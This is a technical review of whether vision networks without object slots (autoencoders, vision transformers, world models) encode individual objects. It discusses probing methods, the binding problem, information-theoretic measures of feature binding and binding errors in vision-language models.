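# Object information in representations of models without object-centric architecture

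## Models with and without object slots, and how they are tested

A neural network for vision converts an image into arrays of numbers, called its internal representation, which it uses to label the image, answer questions about it or reconstruct it. People describe an image as a collection of objects, each with its own properties and position. Some networks are built so that they must represent an image this way. Most are not, and researchers have studied whether these networks learn to encode individual objects anyway.

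A rendered scene is a computer-generated image whose makers know every object and attribute exactly. One such scene might show a red cube, a blue sphere and a green cylinder on a grey floor. A network that stored the picture would hold all the information about the three shapes, as a photograph does. To represent them as three objects, it would also have to tie red to the cube and blue to the sphere. Moving the sphere to the left would change only the numbers that concern the sphere. A second red cube would be represented as another cube, and in a video the network would still represent the cylinder after it rolled out of sight behind the cube. Having one of these abilities does not guarantee having the others.

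### Slot models

A slot model has an architecture that divides a scene into a small set of vectors, the slots, each meant to hold one object. Much of the work on such models builds on a mechanism that Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced. A convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, first produces a grid of feature vectors. The slots start out as random vectors from one shared distribution. The module then compares every feature vector i with every slot j, which gives a score M(i, j), and converts the scores into attention weights:

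attention(i, j) = exp M(i, j) / Σₗ exp M(i, l)

The sum in the denominator runs over the slots, so the attention weights for each feature vector add up to one across slots. Slots therefore compete for image features, since a larger weight for one slot leaves less for the others. Each slot then updates its contents using an average of the features, weighted by attention. The original experiments used three rounds of this process.

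Training pushes the slots to represent objects, since nothing in this procedure refers to them. A decoder turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask that marks where the picture should count. The system uses the masks to blend the pictures into one image, and it learns by making that image match the original. Locatello and colleagues scored the resulting grouping of pixels with the adjusted Rand index, which measures agreement with the true grouping and gives about zero for chance and 100 for a perfect match. Their model reached 98.8 on scenes with up to six simple solids and 91.3 on scenes of flat shapes. When they tried an ordinary network that wrote into separate slot vectors without any competition, the scores dropped to 60.4 and 60.3 respectively. Having several vectors is evidently not enough to group pixels this well, and much of the model's performance comes from the competition.

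High scores on plain coloured shapes can be misleading, though. In *ClevrTex*, Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht (2021) gave the objects and backgrounds realistic textures and found that none of the slot models of the time performed well. They suspected that the models had relied on uniform colour, which coincides with objects in simple scenes.

### Generic models

A generic model has no built-in division into objects. The simplest is the variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses the whole image into a probability distribution and draws a single vector from it to represent the image. Its decoder rebuilds the image from that vector. Training rewards good reconstruction and penalises distributions far from a standard bell curve, which limits how much information the vector can carry. In *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022)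 trained two variants of this model and four slot models on the same five sets of rendered scenes, so differences between the models cannot come from the training images.

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and represents each patch as a vector. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each patch vector with information from the others. The output is a dense representation, a grid with one vector per patch. Many vision transformers add a summary token, an extra vector that belongs to no patch and gathers information about the whole image.

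The vision transformers in these experiments were trained mostly on photographs, but with different methods. DINO and its successors learn to produce matching outputs for different views of the same photograph. CLIP learns to match images with their captions. The masked autoencoder, or MAE, learns to fill in missing patches, and supervised models learn the category labels of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. None of these methods uses outlines of objects. But Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, point out that labels and captions come from people and reflect a division of the world into things. A model trained on them may learn about objects partly by imitating that division, so DINO and MAE, which use neither, offer a cleaner test of whether a model can learn about objects from images alone.

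A masked video predictor applies the same idea to video, which it divides into small blocks that each span a few frames. During training, many of the blocks are hidden, and the network predicts either their pixels or the features that a second network computes from them. Such models usually learn from filmed footage.

The diffusion generator learns to produce images by estimating the random noise that researchers add to pictures during training. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise over many steps, often guided by a text prompt. It has no separate stage for describing a scene, so anyone looking for objects has to read its activations while it is removing noise.

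### The rendered datasets

Four datasets, or families of datasets, supply most of the rendered scenes. Multi-dSprites shows up to five flat shapes, each in a single colour. CLEVR (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016), built to test question answering, shows three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours and two materials against a grey backdrop. CLEVRTex keeps that layout but covers the objects and background with materials from a catalogue of 60, including brickwork, rock and fabric. MOVi is a family of videos made with Kubric (Greff, Belletti and colleagues, 2022), a generator that simulates the physics of a scene and exports the outline, depth and path of every object. The harder MOVi sets are crowded. According to *SAVi++* (2022), each MOVi-D video has 10 to 20 static objects and one to three moving ones, and MOVi-E adds a moving camera.

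A network trained on photographs has been trained on few scenes like these, so if it fails on them, the cause may be the unfamiliar look of the images. But it cannot succeed by having fit the program that generated the scenes, which is possible when a model is trained and tested on the same rendered dataset.

### Probes and what they can show

Most of the evidence comes from probes, small models trained to predict a chosen property from another model's activations. Researchers fix the weights of the network under study, run labelled images through it, and record the activations at one layer. They then train the probe to predict, for instance, the colour and position of each object from these activations, and score it on images not used in training.

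Dittadi and colleagues trained each probe on 10,000 images and tested it on 2,000 others. Single-vector representations were harder to test because nothing in them marks one object as the first and another as the second. The probe therefore predicted a list of all the objects at once, and in one version of the test an algorithm paired predictions with real objects to minimize the total error.

What does a good score prove? Less than it seems to, according to an argument that Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made about language models and that applies equally to images. Let T be the property and R the representation. The information that R carries about T is

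I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T beforehand and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has R. Processing can never add information about T, so R holds at most as much as the input did. Now suppose that no two inputs produce the same representation. Someone could then, in principle, run the encoder backwards and recover the input. Running it backwards is also a kind of processing, so the input holds at most as much as R. The two amounts must be equal. An encoder that can be inverted loses nothing, and it would carry the colour, shape and identity of every object even if it had only scrambled the pixels.

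This matters most for dense representations, which are large enough to keep the whole image in some form. A variational autoencoder compresses the image into a much shorter vector and has to discard some information. Finding object attributes in that vector is therefore mildly informative, but it doesn't show how they are encoded.

Researchers compare probes of different sizes to test how easily object information can be extracted from a representation. A large enough probe can recognize objects from raw pixels, so its success doesn't show that the original network had already extracted the information. Dittadi and colleagues used a linear probe, which only weights and adds up the numbers it receives, and networks with up to three hidden layers. If the linear probe does nearly as well as the deepest one, the original network probably represents the property in a simple form. If only the deep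 probe succeeds, it is hard to tell whether the original network or the probe extracted the property.

Pimentel and colleagues recommend the opposite policy, which is always to use the strongest probe available. The prediction loss of a probe (its cross-entropy) sets a floor under the information in the representation:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − loss of the probe

A better probe raises the lower bound on how much information a representation is known to contain, so a failed probe never proves that information is absent, since a stronger one might have found it. The two policies answer different questions, one about the amount of information and the other about its form, and Pimentel and colleagues themselves conclude by urging researchers to study ease of extraction. Later proposals try to measure this directly. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*,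 count the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representation. This count increases with both the probe's complexity and its errors. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) limits the data available for learning the task, so information that takes many examples to extract counts for less.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed another check. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it, which a probe can do only by memorising the labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. On labelling parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it could have learned nearly any labelling.

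Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks because the ideal solution to one is a lookup table, so high selectivity merely rewards probes that memorize poorly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on a random task even though other tests in the same study had ranked it as highly selective, and it questions the assumption that a representation cannot itself help with random labels. Control tasks remain in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents them as a guard against reading too much into high probe accuracy. They fit vision less well than language. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, notes that they suit properties of single words and that it is unclear how to extend them further. Image patches also have no vocabulary to which researchers could attach random labels.

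Trivial baselines matter more for images. Li and colleagues tested whether a probe could tell if two patches lie on the same object. Most pairs lie on different objects, so answering "different" every time gave 72.6% accuracy, and a probe at 75% would have shown almost nothing. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) examined pairs of patches on objects of the same category in photographs and found that closeness alone ranked a same-object pair above a different-object pair 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing. After the study balanced the two kinds of pair by distance and direction, closeness no longer helped to tell them apart. For object attributes, Dittadi and colleagues used as their baseline the best score a probe could get by giving the same answer for every image. Belinkov describes another baseline, a network with randomised weights, from which probes can often read a surprising amount.

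Even a careful probe can decode a property that the network does not use, because the probe is trained separately from the network. Belinkov reviews experiments in which researchers removed a decodable property from a language model's activations and found that the model's performance did not necessarily drop much. To show that a model uses object information, researchers have to change that information and check whether the output changes.

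### The binding problem

*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) gives the fullest case for doubting that generic models represent objects at all. It defines the binding problem as the inability of existing networks to combine information spread across the network flexibly, as the situation requires. In the paper's example, a network has one feature each for red, green, apple and pear. A red apple beside a green pear activates all four features, and so does a green apple beside a red pear. The network therefore represents which features are present but not which belong together.

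It could escape by keeping a separate feature for every combination, such as red-apple and red-pear. Those two features would then have nothing in common, and the network could no longer see that the two fruits share a colour. Greff and colleagues conclude that a good representation of objects needs three properties at once:

- Separation: information about one object does not interfere with information about another, and the features of an object appear and disappear together.
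- Common format: the same kind of description serves every object, so that any two can be compared.
- Disentanglement: attributes such as colour and shape occupy distinct features that can vary independently.

Slots are the simplest way to keep the representations of different objects separate, and slots that share their weights also represent every object in the same format. Greff and colleagues note that the grid inside a convolutional network can also count as a set of slots, each tied to a place in the image. An object that moves changes slot, which makes its identity hard to track. A vision transformer also starts by dividing the image by location, into patches, so an object that covers a dozen patches has a dozen vectors. Li and colleagues reason that any grouping into objects must therefore lie in relations between patch vectors.

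Greff and colleagues did not expect ordinary training to solve the binding problem. A year earlier, *A Perspective on Objects and Systematic Generalization in Model-Based RL* (van Steenkiste, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2019) had argued that objects do not simply emerge in neural networks that model the world. Much of the evidence in the 2020 paper concerns behaviour, such as image classifiers that rely on texture more than shape, or game-playing agents that fail when someone shifts the paddle in Breakout. But a network could have these weaknesses for some other reason and still encode objects. Li and colleagues, by contrast, think a transformer can learn to bind if its training rewards binding. Deciding between the two positions requires looking inside the models, and *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since provided a way to measure binding in bits.

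To say that a network encodes objects can mean any of the following, and each claim needs its own test:

- A probe can read the attributes of each object, such as colour and position.
- The representation records which features belong to the same object (feature binding).
- Two patch vectors reveal whether their patches lie on one object (the same-object signal).
- The representation tells apart two objects of one category, or two identical objects (individuation).
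- An object stays in the representation while it is out of sight (permanence).
- The model uses the object information, so that altering it alters the output.
- Each object has its own part of the representation, which changes to other objects leave alone (separation).
- A downstream model needs little computation and little data to use the information (explicitness).

If generic models with different training pass the same tests, that supports convergence, the idea that different learners arrive at the same units because of structure in the world or the data. If only slot models pass them, the more likely explanation is architectural imposition, where a model represents objects only because its design forces it to.

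## Object attributes in single-vector autoencoders

The weakest claim about a generic model is that a probe can read each object's attributes from its representation. With a single-vector representation, the probe must predict the colour, shape, size and position of every object in a scene from that one vector. Success would show only that the encoder kept this information when it compressed the image.

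### Matching predictions to objects

Researchers can easily test a slot model for object attributes by applying the same small probe to every slot, so that each copy predicts one object's attributes. A single vector isn't divided into slots, so the probe has to predict the attributes of all the objects at once. If an image shows a red ball and a blue ball, "red, blue" and "blue, red" are equally good descriptions, and researchers have to decide which one to count as correct.

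Dittadi and colleagues tried two solutions. Loss matching pairs the entries in the list with the real objects so that the total error is as low as possible. Deterministic matching sorts the real objects by their properties in a fixed order, and the probe has to reproduce the sorted list.

When the correct answer is a sorted list of objects, a small change in the image can change the answer abruptly. For example, if a red ball near the bottom of the image has a horizontal position of 0.49 and a blue ball near the top has one of 0.51, a list sorted from left to right starts with a red ball at the bottom. If the red ball moves to 0.53, the image barely changes, but the correct list now starts with a blue ball at the top. A linear probe cannot produce such a jump, because a small change in its input causes only a proportionally small change in its output. A deeper probe can approximate the jump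 with a very steep slope, but it has to learn where to put that slope.

Loss matching removes this jump, since the probe can list the red ball first wherever it goes. However, it also lets a probe score fairly well without using the image. If every image in a dataset contains three objects, a probe can always predict one on the left, one in the middle and one on the right, and the algorithm will pair each guess with a nearby object. A slot probe that ignores its input makes the same prediction for every slot, so its best guess for a position is the average position.

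### Autoencoders and slot models on the same scenes

In the main study of this question, Dittadi and colleagues trained 250 models from scratch. On each of five rendered datasets, they trained four slot models with ten random seeds each and two variational autoencoders with five each. Besides Slot Attention, the slot models were MONet and GENESIS, which pick out objects one after another, and SPACE, which draws boxes around objects on a grid. The two autoencoders differed only in their decoders. One decoder was an ordinary convolutional network, and the other copied the vector to every cell of a small grid and added the cell's coordinates before drawing the image.

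The datasets were CLEVR scenes with at most six objects, Multi-dSprites, Tetrominoes (three Tetris pieces on a black background), Shapestacks (towers of blocks) and Objects Room. Objects Room has no labels for object properties, so the probes covered only the other four datasets.

To make the comparison fair, the study set the length of each autoencoder's vector to 64 times the number of slots a slot model would have on the same dataset, or 448 numbers for CLEVR and 256 for Tetrominoes. Dittadi and colleagues scored categorical properties, such as shape, by accuracy and numerical properties, such as position, by R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain. The baseline for the autoencoders was a constant answer trained under the same matching rules.

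The autoencoders usually scored lower than the slot models, though not always by much. The results varied by attribute:

- Colour and size in CLEVR came out relatively well, and clearly above the constant answer. A linear probe was enough, and deeper probes did not help.
- Colour in Tetrominoes was also clearly above the constant answer.
- Shape in Tetrominoes and colour in Shapestacks were no better than guessing with a linear probe, but reached relatively high accuracy with one or two hidden layers.
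- Horizontal and vertical position in CLEVR, Multi-dSprites and Tetrominoes had good scores, as did size in Multi-dSprites, but in these cases the constant answer already scored well.
- Many other attributes stayed close to the constant answer whatever the size of the probe.

Dittadi and colleagues concluded that the information is present in the autoencoder vectors but less explicit and harder to use. The results for Tetrominoes shapes fit this conclusion well, since a deeper probe recovered information that the linear probe had not. The evidence is weaker for attributes that no probe could predict. The encoder may have discarded them, or they may be in a form that a probe with three hidden layers could not decode after training on 10,000 labelled images. The position scores are also weaker evidence than they appear, because matching accounts for part of them.

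The study also changed the colour, texture or shape of one object and checked whether the probes could still describe the others. The probes mostly could for slot models. For the autoencoders, their accuracy was often so close to that of always predicting the same value, even before this change, that no firm conclusion was possible.

### Was the comparison fair?

In the doctoral thesis that includes the study, *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, Dittadi (2022) doubts that the comparison was fair to the autoencoder. The task is to predict the properties of a set of objects, which suits a representation that is already a set. The autoencoder probe has a larger input and output, and it cannot reuse what it learns about one object for the next.

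A linear probe on a slot of 64 numbers needs 64 weights for each value it predicts. On CLEVR, the autoencoder probe takes 448 numbers as input and predicts seven descriptions instead of one, so it needs 49 times as many weights in total. Both probes are trained on the same images, but the slot probe gets a separate training example from every object in an image. Some of the gap between the two kinds of model may therefore come from the probes.

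The comparison also favoured the autoencoders in other ways. They were relatively large, although the largest slot models had a similar number of parameters, and the autoencoders' probes could gain from guessing. Dittadi also notes that autoencoders are easier to train than slot models, which are sensitive to their settings and random starting points. Dittadi leaves open whether simple models would be good enough if they were larger and had more data, and suggests harder tasks for a fairer comparison, such as answering questions about a scene. Researchers have since tried this task with autoencoder vectors.

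### Scenes with an unfamiliar number of objects

Dittadi tested the ten autoencoders, which had been trained on images with at most six objects, on CLEVR images with more than six. An autoencoder that had only memorized typical scenes should fail this test. In the examples in the thesis, the autoencoders seem to redraw the right number of objects, though some have the wrong properties. Over the whole test set, their reconstruction error rose more than that of the slot models, which can use another slot for an extra object. A single vector can evidently represent a seventh object, but less reliably than a slot model can.

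Generating new images is a different test, because the model has no input image showing how many objects to draw. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, trained variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks on images that all had the same number of objects. An adversarial network turns a random vector into an image and is trained to produce images that a second network mistakes for real ones. People then counted the objects in the generated images. After training on images of six dots, the model drew four to nine. After training on images of three objects, the models typically drew two to five. The training sets had between 100,000 and a million images, so lack of data is an unlikely explanation.

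The spread of the errors grew with the number of objects, as it does when monkeys judge quantities. When the training images had either two or ten objects, the model behaved like a mixture of two models, one for each number. When they had either two or four, it generated images with three objects more often than such a mixture would, even though no training image had three.

These models can add an object to a scene or leave one out, but they don't enforce a rule about the number of objects. It is less clear what this means for the vectors that an encoder produces from real images, because an autoencoder generates images from random vectors, which may fall in gaps between the vectors of training images. A generated image could then have the wrong number of objects even if the encoder represents the number in real images correctly.

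Training can also correct the count. *Negative Data Augmentation* (2021) repeated the experiment with an adversarial network, using images with the wrong number of objects as additional fakes, and reported that the network then kept to six dots. Models that do not work from a single vector also miscount. *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (2025) trained diffusion generators on images of elephants and found that they produced the exact number in only 24.2% of cases. The figure for rabbits, which were not in the training images, was 22.0%.

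### Reading positions from video games

Every object in a video game has a fixed role, so a probe's outputs don't need to be matched to objects. In Pong, for example, one output can always predict the ball's horizontal position and another its vertical position. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, used this to test encoders on 22 Atari games. They worked out where each game stores its variables in memory, which gave them 308 labels, including the positions of players, enemies and missiles.

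All the encoders had the same convolutional design and produced a vector of 256 numbers, but they learned from game frames in different ways. One was a variational autoencoder, and another predicted the pixels of the next frame. Anand and colleagues proposed a third, which learned to tell pairs of consecutive frames from pairs that were further apart, using small patches of the frame as well as the whole frame. For comparison, they also included an encoder with random weights and one that learned directly from the labels.

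The table gives F1 scores for the linear probes. F1 combines the share of a probe's answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1, and always giving the most common answer scores 0.14 on average.

| What the probe predicts | Random weights | Autoencoder | Next-frame pixels | Consecutive frames | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of small objects | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
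| Position of the player | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Position of other objects | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Average over all games | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

On average, object information was slightly harder to read from the trained autoencoder than from an untrained network. In Pong, the autoencoder scored 0.09, about the same as a constant guess.

Anand and colleagues offer a likely reason. An autoencoder learns by reproducing pixels, and a ball covers so few of them that leaving it out barely increases the reconstruction error. The same explanation would apply to rendered scenes with small objects, but less to the large, brightly coloured shapes that fill much of a Tetrominoes image.

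Other training methods miss different attributes. The game Boxing shows a clock, and a model can identify which frames belong together from the clock alone. One method that compared only whole frames scored 0.79 on the clock but 0.04 on the player's vertical position. The pixel predictor scored 0.27 on the clock and 0.43 on the player's position.

The Atari results suggest that the single vector did not limit the autoencoder's scores, since the same encoder design, also with a vector of 256 numbers, scored far higher when trained differently. The scoring was also somewhat strict for positions, because the probe had to choose among 256 exact values and a near miss counted as an error.

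### Latent world models

More recent single-vector models learn by predicting what happens next, without drawing any pixels. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained such a model on recordings of simulated tasks. A small vision transformer turns each frame into a vector z of 192 numbers, taken from its summary token. A second network receives this vector and the action that the agent takes, and predicts the vector of the next frame, ẑ. Training minimizes

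‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · R(Z)

The first term is the prediction error. The model could bring it to zero by giving every frame the same vector, so the second term, R(Z), penalizes sets of vectors that are not normally distributed in every direction. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In one task, Push-T, a dot pushes a T-shaped block across a flat surface. The model learned from 20,000 recordings of this task alone. Linear probes predicted the dot's position with a correlation of 0.974 to the true value, the block's position with 0.986 and the block's angle with 0.902. Probes with a hidden layer reached at least 0.99 on all three. Features from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on about 124 million images, gave better linear results for the block, with 0.997 for position and 0.979 for angle. In a task with a robot arm and a cube, however, every model that Maes and colleagues tested did poorly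 on the cube's orientation.

The system also uses this information to plan. It searches for actions whose predicted outcome has a vector close to that of a goal image, and it solves Push-T more often than a similar model with less accurate probe results. Maes and colleagues also tested the model on altered recordings. Its prediction error rose significantly in all three environments they tried when an object suddenly moved to a random place, but the rise was smaller and not significant when an object changed colour. The model's predictions seem to depend more on where objects are than on what they look like.

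This is a large improvement on the Atari autoencoder. A linear probe can accurately locate the dot in Push-T, even though the dot is small. The training method probably explains much of this, because the dot's position matters for predicting the next frame however few pixels it covers. The model also receives the actions that move the dot, while the Atari encoders received no actions. Still, the two sets of scores are not directly comparable, and the world model's probe results lack a comparison with an untrained network, which did surprisingly well in Atari.

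The scenes are also much simpler than CLEVR's. Push-T has one dot and one block, and the robot task has one cube. Each object has a fixed role, as in Atari, so the probe can list the objects in a fixed order. These results show that one vector can hold precise positions for a few distinct objects, but not whether it can do so for six interchangeable ones.

### Interchangeable objects

Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues (2023) argue in *Object-Centric Architectures Enable Efficient Causal Representation Learning* that fixed vectors cause a problem here. Their argument concerns methods that try to recover the true properties behind an image, with each property in its own place in the vector. Such methods assume that the function from properties to images is injective, meaning that two different lists of properties never produce the same image.

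With interchangeable objects, the assumption is false. Let z list the properties of two balls, one after the other, and let g be the process that turns the list into an image. If Π swaps the two balls in the list, then

g(z) = g(Πz)

The lists differ whenever the balls differ in any way, including position, but the image is the same. An encoder therefore cannot determine from the image which list is the true one.

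Choosing an order and sticking to it does not solve this either. Mansouri and colleagues explain why, using a ring of balls that rotates until each has taken the place of the next. The same problem arises with two identical balls at opposite ends of a line that rotates by half a turn. If the vector follows each ball smoothly, the two balls have swapped places in the vector by the end. But the final image is identical to the first, so the encoder has to give it the same vector as before. The vector must therefore jump at some point during the rotation. Loss matching cannot remove this jump, because it changes only how researchers score the list.

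Mansouri and colleagues trained a standard convolutional network on pairs of rendered images that differed in one property of one object. They measured how well its outputs correlated with the objects' true positions, where 1 is perfect. When each object had its own fixed colour, so the objects could be told apart, the network scored 0.96 with two objects and 0.98 with four. When colours were random, it scored 0.40 and 0.21. A slot model with a step that matches objects between the two images scored 1.00 and 0.98.

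The paper states that a network given interchangeable objects can score at most 1/k, where k is the number of objects. The results for position agree with this. But when the network also had to recover colour, size and rotation, it scored 0.58 with two objects and 0.42 with three, above the limits of 0.50 and 0.33. Performance does drop, but the 1/k limit does not seem to hold in general.

The objection also rules out only vectors in which certain numbers always belong to "the first ball". A single vector can still contain the positions of both balls without assigning specific numbers to each. For example, a fixed-length vector could store how much of each cell in a fine grid over the image is covered by the balls. Swapping two identical balls leaves this vector unchanged, and rotating them changes it smoothly.

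A probe that has to turn this grid into a list must introduce both the order and the jump, which is difficult for a small probe and impossible for a linear one. This may partly explain why Dittadi and colleagues found so many attributes hard to read from autoencoder vectors, along with any information the encoders had discarded. A low score on their test can therefore mean that the vector accurately represents the scene as an unordered collection of objects.

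## Which features belong to which object

Feature binding distinguishes a red square beside a blue circle from a blue square beside a red circle. To measure it in vision transformers, Huang and colleagues first defined which information about a scene counts as binding.

### A definition in bits

The definition requires two fixed lists, one of features, such as eight colours and eight shapes, and one of possible objects, each a different combination of features. The feature code of a scene, F, has one entry per feature, which is 1 if the feature appears anywhere in the scene and 0 otherwise. The object code, O, does the same for each possible object. For a scene with a red square and a blue circle, F has ones for red, blue, square and circle, while O has ones for "red square" and "blue circle".

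If Z is the network's representation of the scene, its binding information is

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

where H again stands for uncertainty, here about which objects are present.

This quantity still includes information about features, because knowing which features are present narrows down the possible objects. Anyone who knows O can work out F, so the information that Z carries about O splits into what it reveals about F and what it reveals about O once F is known. The second part is the conditional binding information:

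I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

Uncertainty about the objects varies between datasets. To compare datasets, Huang and colleagues divide binding information by H(O), the uncertainty about the objects, and conditional binding information by H(O | F), the uncertainty that remains once the features are known. Both results are fractions between 0 and 1.

The object code records which kinds of object are present, but not how many of each. Two red squares produce the same code as one, unless position counts as a feature. The measure therefore doesn't test whether a network can tell identical objects apart.

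### A small example

Suppose every scene holds two different objects out of a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. There are six equally likely scenes:

| Objects in the scene | Features present |
|---|---|
| Red square, red circle | Red, square, circle |
| Red square, blue square | Red, blue, square |
| Red square, blue circle | Red, blue, square, circle |
| Red circle, blue square | Red, blue, square, circle |
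| Red circle, blue circle | Red, blue, circle |
| Blue square, blue circle | Blue, square, circle |

With six equally likely scenes, H(O) = log₂ 6, or about 2.585 bits. Four of the feature lists occur in one scene each, and the list with all four features occurs in two scenes, so

H(F) = 4 × (1/6) × log₂ 6 + (1/3) × log₂ 3 ≈ 2.252 bits

A representation that only lists the features present has 2.252 bits of binding information, about 87% of H(O), even though it doesn't encode which features belong to which object. Someone with only this list could name the right scene five times out of six.

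The remaining 0.333 bits come from the two scenes with all four features, "red square, blue circle" and "red circle, blue square". These scenes make up a third of the cases, and telling them apart takes one bit. Only this part of the information tests binding. The conditional measure isolates this part, and the feature list scores zero on it.

### How a probe estimates the bits

H(O | Z) is hard to compute directly for a real network, so Huang and colleagues estimate it with a probe that assigns a probability to each possible object code. The probe's cross-entropy loss is the average number of bits by which the correct code surprises it. If p stands for the true probabilities given Z and q for the probe's, then

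loss = H(O | Z) + D(p ‖ q)

D(p ‖ q) measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. The loss is therefore at least H(O | Z), so H(O) minus the loss is at most the binding information.

The conditional estimate can be too high because it subtracts an estimate of feature information, which can be too low if the probe is weak. This error was small in the main experiment, where the feature probes had losses of only 1.2 to 1.6 bits.

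With dozens of possible objects, there are too many codes for one probe to choose from. Huang and colleagues instead trained a separate probe for each object, gave it the correct answers for all objects earlier in the list, and added up the losses. Without the earlier answers, the total loss of one type of probe rose from 22.0 to 27.3 bits, because the presence of one object changes the odds that the next is present.

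### The summary token and the patch vectors

The main experiment used drawings of coloured shapes. For each image, a program picked six of eight colours and six of eight shapes, then placed 18 of the 36 possible combinations at random positions without overlap. Many objects therefore shared a colour or a shape. On the test images, H(O) was 39.9 bits and H(F) was 7.0, so a list of features alone would score 18% here instead of 87%. The network was DINOv2-Large, trained on photographs. The test images used sets of features that had not occurred together in the probes' training images.

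| Probe | What it reads | Binding information | Share of H(O) | Beyond features | Share of H(O given F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Summary token | 5.7 bits | 14.3% | 0.3 bits | 0.8% |
| Quadratic | Summary token | 17.9 bits | 44.9% | 12.5 bits | 37.9% |
| Deep network | Summary token | 19.4 bits | 48.5% | 13.9 bits | 42.4% |
| Attention | All patch vectors | 36.8 bits | 92.2% | 31.0 bits | 94.1% |

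The linear probe found almost nothing beyond the features themselves. A quadratic probe, which also multiplies pairs of numbers from the summary token, recovered 12.2 more bits of conditional binding information. The deep probe, with about three million parameters, added little more. Most of the binding information these probes could find in the summary token is therefore in quadratic form.

A variant of the quadratic probe used one set of weights for each colour and one for each shape, so the probes for "red square" and "red circle" shared their weights for red. To test for a red square, it computed one vector with the weights for red and another with the weights for square, and checked how well the two matched. It had a sixth as many parameters as the original probe but lost only 2.4 bits. The summary token seems to represent objects as combinations of reusable colours and shapes, which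 is one of the properties that Greff and colleagues wanted in a good representation.

Huang and colleagues' best probe recovered less than half of the binding information from the summary token. They conclude that the token encodes less than half, but a better probe might recover more.

The attention probe compares a learned query with every patch vector, averages the patch vectors weighted by how well they match, and applies a quadratic probe to the result. When the object in question was present, the best-matching patch almost always showed it.

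The 92% result shows that a fairly simple probe could extract binding information after all the layers of DINOv2 had transformed it, but it doesn't show that training taught the network to bind. The image already contains all of that information, and the patch vectors have room to keep it. A patch that shows a red square has red and square in the same place, so a network could keep the two together by keeping its patch vectors in order. Running the same probe on an untrained network would help to settle whether training is responsible.

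### More combinations, hidden surfaces and photographs

Further experiments varied the scenes and used probes that took the summary token and the average of all patch vectors as input. Averaging discards the location of each patch, so these scores are much lower than the attention probe's and can be compared only with one another.

Huang and colleagues tested CLIP while increasing the number of colours and shapes from one to seven each. The number of possible bindings grew exponentially, to about 2⁴³. The share of conditional binding information that the probes recovered fell, but far more slowly than the number of bindings grew.

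Another experiment tested DINOv2-Large on CLEVR scenes as the camera was gradually lowered, so that the objects hid more of one another. The share fell steadily from 58.7% to 45.0%. Feature information alone cannot explain this drop, because the conditional measure subtracts it. The share may have fallen because overlapping objects have unclear boundaries, which makes it harder to tell which surface a colour belongs to.

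The photographs came from Visual Genome, a collection in which people have labelled objects and their attributes. Huang and colleagues kept the 20 most frequent kinds of object and paired them with either 20 colours or 20 common attributes.

| Model | Coloured shapes | CLEVR | Photographs, colours | Photographs, attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 41.8% | 61.0% | 41.8% | 47.0% |
| CLIP, 224-pixel images | 47.7% | 68.1% | 45.8% | 39.9% |
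| CLIP, 336-pixel images | 56.4% | 68.5% | 46.4% | 45.6% |

Binding is about as easy to recover from photographs as from the drawings, but harder than from CLEVR. Nobody controls which objects appear together in photographs, so the study had to estimate H(O | F) by assuming that objects occur independently. This makes the figures for photographs less certain, because objects do tend to occur together, as they do in kitchens and streets. CLIP's scores rose on all four datasets when it received larger images, so part of the apparent limit on binding comes from limited visual detail.

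### Binding errors in vision-language models

A vision-language model gives written answers to questions about images. Usually, a vision transformer turns the image into patch vectors, and a language model takes these vectors and the question as input. If the patch vectors contain nearly all the binding information, such a model should rarely attach a colour to the wrong shape.

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, found that vision language models often assigned features to the wrong object. They tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which much stronger models have since replaced. The results are therefore evidence of how binding can fail, but may be a poor guide to the error rates of current models.

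In one test, taken from research on human vision, the models had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts. A list of the features in the image isn't enough to do this, because red, green, L and T are all present whether or not the target is there. With about five objects, the models were right roughly 90% of the time, and accuracy dropped substantially as the number rose to 50. When the target was the only green shape among red ones, accuracy was perfect regardless of the number of objects.

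The comparison is partly confounded because finding a green L requires telling small letters apart, while finding the only green shape doesn't require recognizing shapes. Some of the errors may therefore come from misread letters.

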